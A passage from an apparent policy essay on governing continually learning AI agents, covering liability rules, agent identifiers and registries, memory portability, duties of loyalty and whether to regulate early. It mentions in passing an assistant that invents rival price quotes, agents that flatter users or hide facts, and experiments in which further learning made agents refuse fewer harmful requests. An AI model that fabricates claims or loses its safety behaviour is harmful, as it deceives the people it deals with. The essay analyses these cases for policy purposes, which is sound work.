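Writing in Mint, Matthan uses the history of electricity to propose who should be liable for a death like the patient's. Bad wiring used to shock people and burn down houses, and the law came to hold the power company responsible only up to the meter. Similarly, he argues, an AI developer should have to build safety measures that survive continual learning, but its liability should end there. Whoever uses the AI and lets it learn should be strictly liable, meaning that they pay for any harm even if they took every precaution. Under this rule, the hospital would have to compensate the patient's family, and the threat of such claims would make other hospitals careful.

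Users often know the least about how to prevent harm from an AI. Wilf-Townsend describes a developer that carefully removes racial bias from a model. A software firm then adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate again. In one sense the agent caused the problem, but the developer is much better able to detect it.

Suppose a flaw like the hospital assistant's affects 1,000 hospitals. The developer could have prevented it with a change costing £2 million, or £2,000 per hospital, while each hospital would have to spend £50,000 on tests to find it. It would be cheaper overall if the developer had the strongest reason to act. Under Matthan's rule, a large hospital might give the developer that reason by refusing to buy without a guarantee, but the restaurateur lacks the bargaining power to do so.

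The comparison with electricity is also weaker than it looks, because a power company has no control over a customer's wiring, while an AI developer designs how its assistant learns, often runs it on its own servers, and can change it overnight. Matthan would protect developers only after they had built lasting safety measures. The experiments described earlier, in which notes or further training made agents refuse fewer harmful requests, suggest that developers have not yet done so.

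Deliberate misuse is an easier case. Wilf-Townsend thinks there is a strong argument for holding users responsible if they intentionally train an AI to do something illegal, though some of those users would be hard to find and others would be too poor to pay.

Liability makes someone legally responsible for what an AI does, which is one part of oversight. It could also support social norms, because an owner who must pay for harm an agent causes has a reason to care how it treats strangers. Liability doesn't require the state to monitor anyone, but hospitals and employers would probably keep detailed logs to defend themselves, and those logs would include patients and staff.

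Matthan wants India to adopt his rule first. The EU has chosen a different approach, at least for consumer products and injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The family could therefore bring a claim against the assistant's manufacturer over something the assistant had learned in the hospital. The directive would not help the fish supplier who cut his prices because of an invented quote, since it covers death, injury and certain kinds of damage but not lost income alone.

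### Identifiers and registries

The supplier would first need to know whose agent had lied to him. In 2024 the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving identifiers to individual AI instances, much as each aircraft has its own registration number. People dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up its safety certificates or find out who to contact if it malfunctioned.

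Identifiers would help with norms as well as oversight. A restaurant could refuse bookings from one agent that kept leaving tables empty, instead of blocking everyone who used the same product, as Amazon did with Muse. But an agent that keeps learning can change under the same identifier, so a certificate would have to record the date and state of the instance it described. If the restaurateur restored Monday's backup of an agent and kept Friday's version running, two agents with different habits would also share one identifier until somebody issued another.

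The loss of privacy could be large, since businesses that saw the same number could combine their records into a profile of the agent's owner. An agent could avoid this by using a different number with each business, while a registry kept the owner's name and released it only under a court order. Owners would then have to trust the registry.

According to CERRE, providers of high-risk systems already have to register them in an EU database. The database lists systems, but not the individual copies that learn. A common registry for agents on the open internet still lacks the funding and trust it would need.

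### Portable memory, interoperability and loyalty

Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask whether people own their agents' memories or only rent them. They expect some companies to resist letting users move these memories to another company's agent, and to argue that the agent's insights are company property or that moving memories is a security risk.

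A right to move an agent's memories to another company would reduce the lock-in described in the previous section. It would do little for shared beliefs or norms, and it could make oversight harder. If the restaurateur moved his assistant's notes, the note about rival quotes would move with them, and the new company might have no log of where it came from. The file would also contain details about staff, relatives and suppliers who had never agreed to the move. But the right could improve the owner's own privacy by making it easier to leave a company that misused the data.

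EU data protection law already grants part of this right. It lets people get much of the data they gave a company in a form that another company's software can read. But regulators have interpreted this provision to exclude the company's inferences from that data, which may be the most useful part of an agent's memory.

People who move their old agent's memory to a new agent also need the new one to have access to the services that the old one used. Von Thun wants governments to require interoperability, so that people can switch easily, and to use competition law to stop large technology companies from favouring their own agents. For example, if Google's agent can work inside Android, Google might have to give rival agents the same access. More companies would then handle sensitive data, so each would need to meet the same security standards.

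Interoperability could also make it harder for businesses to protect norms by denying access. Resy controlled access to its own site, so it could lock out users whose agents checked for tables too often. Resy would have lost that power if the law had required it to admit every agent. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting businesses refuse an agent because of how it behaves, but not because of which company made it. The law would then need a way to tell a real complaint about behaviour from an excuse to shut out a competitor.

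Von Thun also wants a ban on invasive surveillance, and a rule that an agent must put its user ahead of the company that owns it. The surveillance ban is the only measure here aimed mainly at privacy. The duty of loyalty might help protect shared beliefs, since flattering people or hiding facts from them is rarely in their interest. Both proposals come from a campaigner, and neither includes a way for a court to decide what an agent's user wants.

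Frazier and Joseph give an example of how hard that decision can be. An agent notices that its user goes to the pub after long days of meetings, and starts reserving a table whenever the calendar is full. But the user is trying to drink less. Booking the table fits the user's habits but works against the user's goal, and the agent could break a duty of loyalty either by booking it or by deciding that it knows better than the user.

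Loyalty to one person can also harm others. An assistant that cared only about the restaurateur might be more willing to invent rival quotes. Lawyers owe loyalty to their clients but may not lie to a court for them. A duty of loyalty for AI agents would need similar limits, because otherwise it would make agents less trustworthy to everyone except their owners, who could trust them more.

### Whether to act before the technology settles

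In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that it would be unwise to fix safety rules now, because nobody knows what AI will look like even in a year, and a law built around tests before release would entrench an outdated and possibly harmful approach. The compute thresholds give his argument some support, because lawmakers chose them for models that stop learning once they are released.

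von Thun draws the opposite lesson from the past two decades, in which governments mostly waited to regulate online markets until a few companies controlled them. He wants rules in place while the market for agents is still competitive.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Patel objects to safety checks designed for a particular kind of technology, while von Thun mainly wants duties about competition, data and loyalty. A right to switch companies would make sense whether assistants learned through notes or weights, although harder to carry out with weights. A rule about which tests to run before release might not make sense for both. Wilf-Townsend takes a position between them. He accepts that continual learning may never arrive or may prove harmless, but thinks lawmakers should consider now whether their rules would work if it does arrive.

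For rules that do depend on the technology, the choice resembles a bet. Let $q$ be the chance that a rule written today will suit the AIs that arrive, $H$ the harm it would prevent in that case, and $C$ the cost of being stuck with it if it doesn't suit them. Acting now is worthwhile if

$$qH > (1-q)C.$$

With $q = 0.4$, $H = 10$ and $C = 8$, the left side is 4 and the right side is 4.8, so waiting is better. If making the rule expire after three years halves $C$, the right side falls to 2.4 and acting is better. These numbers are invented, but they show why an expiry date could matter more than a better forecast. Patel could reply that rules are hard to remove once regulators and companies have built their work around them, so legislators would renew the law.

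EU legislators can revise AI rules within months. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law the following July, before the main high-risk duties had begun. But legislators changed dates and procedures, and kept the idea of comparing a system with the version its provider first assessed.

The postponement also affects anyone who buys a learning system early. Under the European Union amendment, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the company may keep selling new copies of the same model. If the hospital assistant had been launched in July 2028, its provider could have argued that the design, including the way it learns, had never changed, even though every hospital's copy had. The amendment doesn't settle whether what a system learns counts as a change in its design. Systems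 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The duties would therefore have applied about five months before the patient died if the hospital counted as a public authority, but might still not have applied if it was private.
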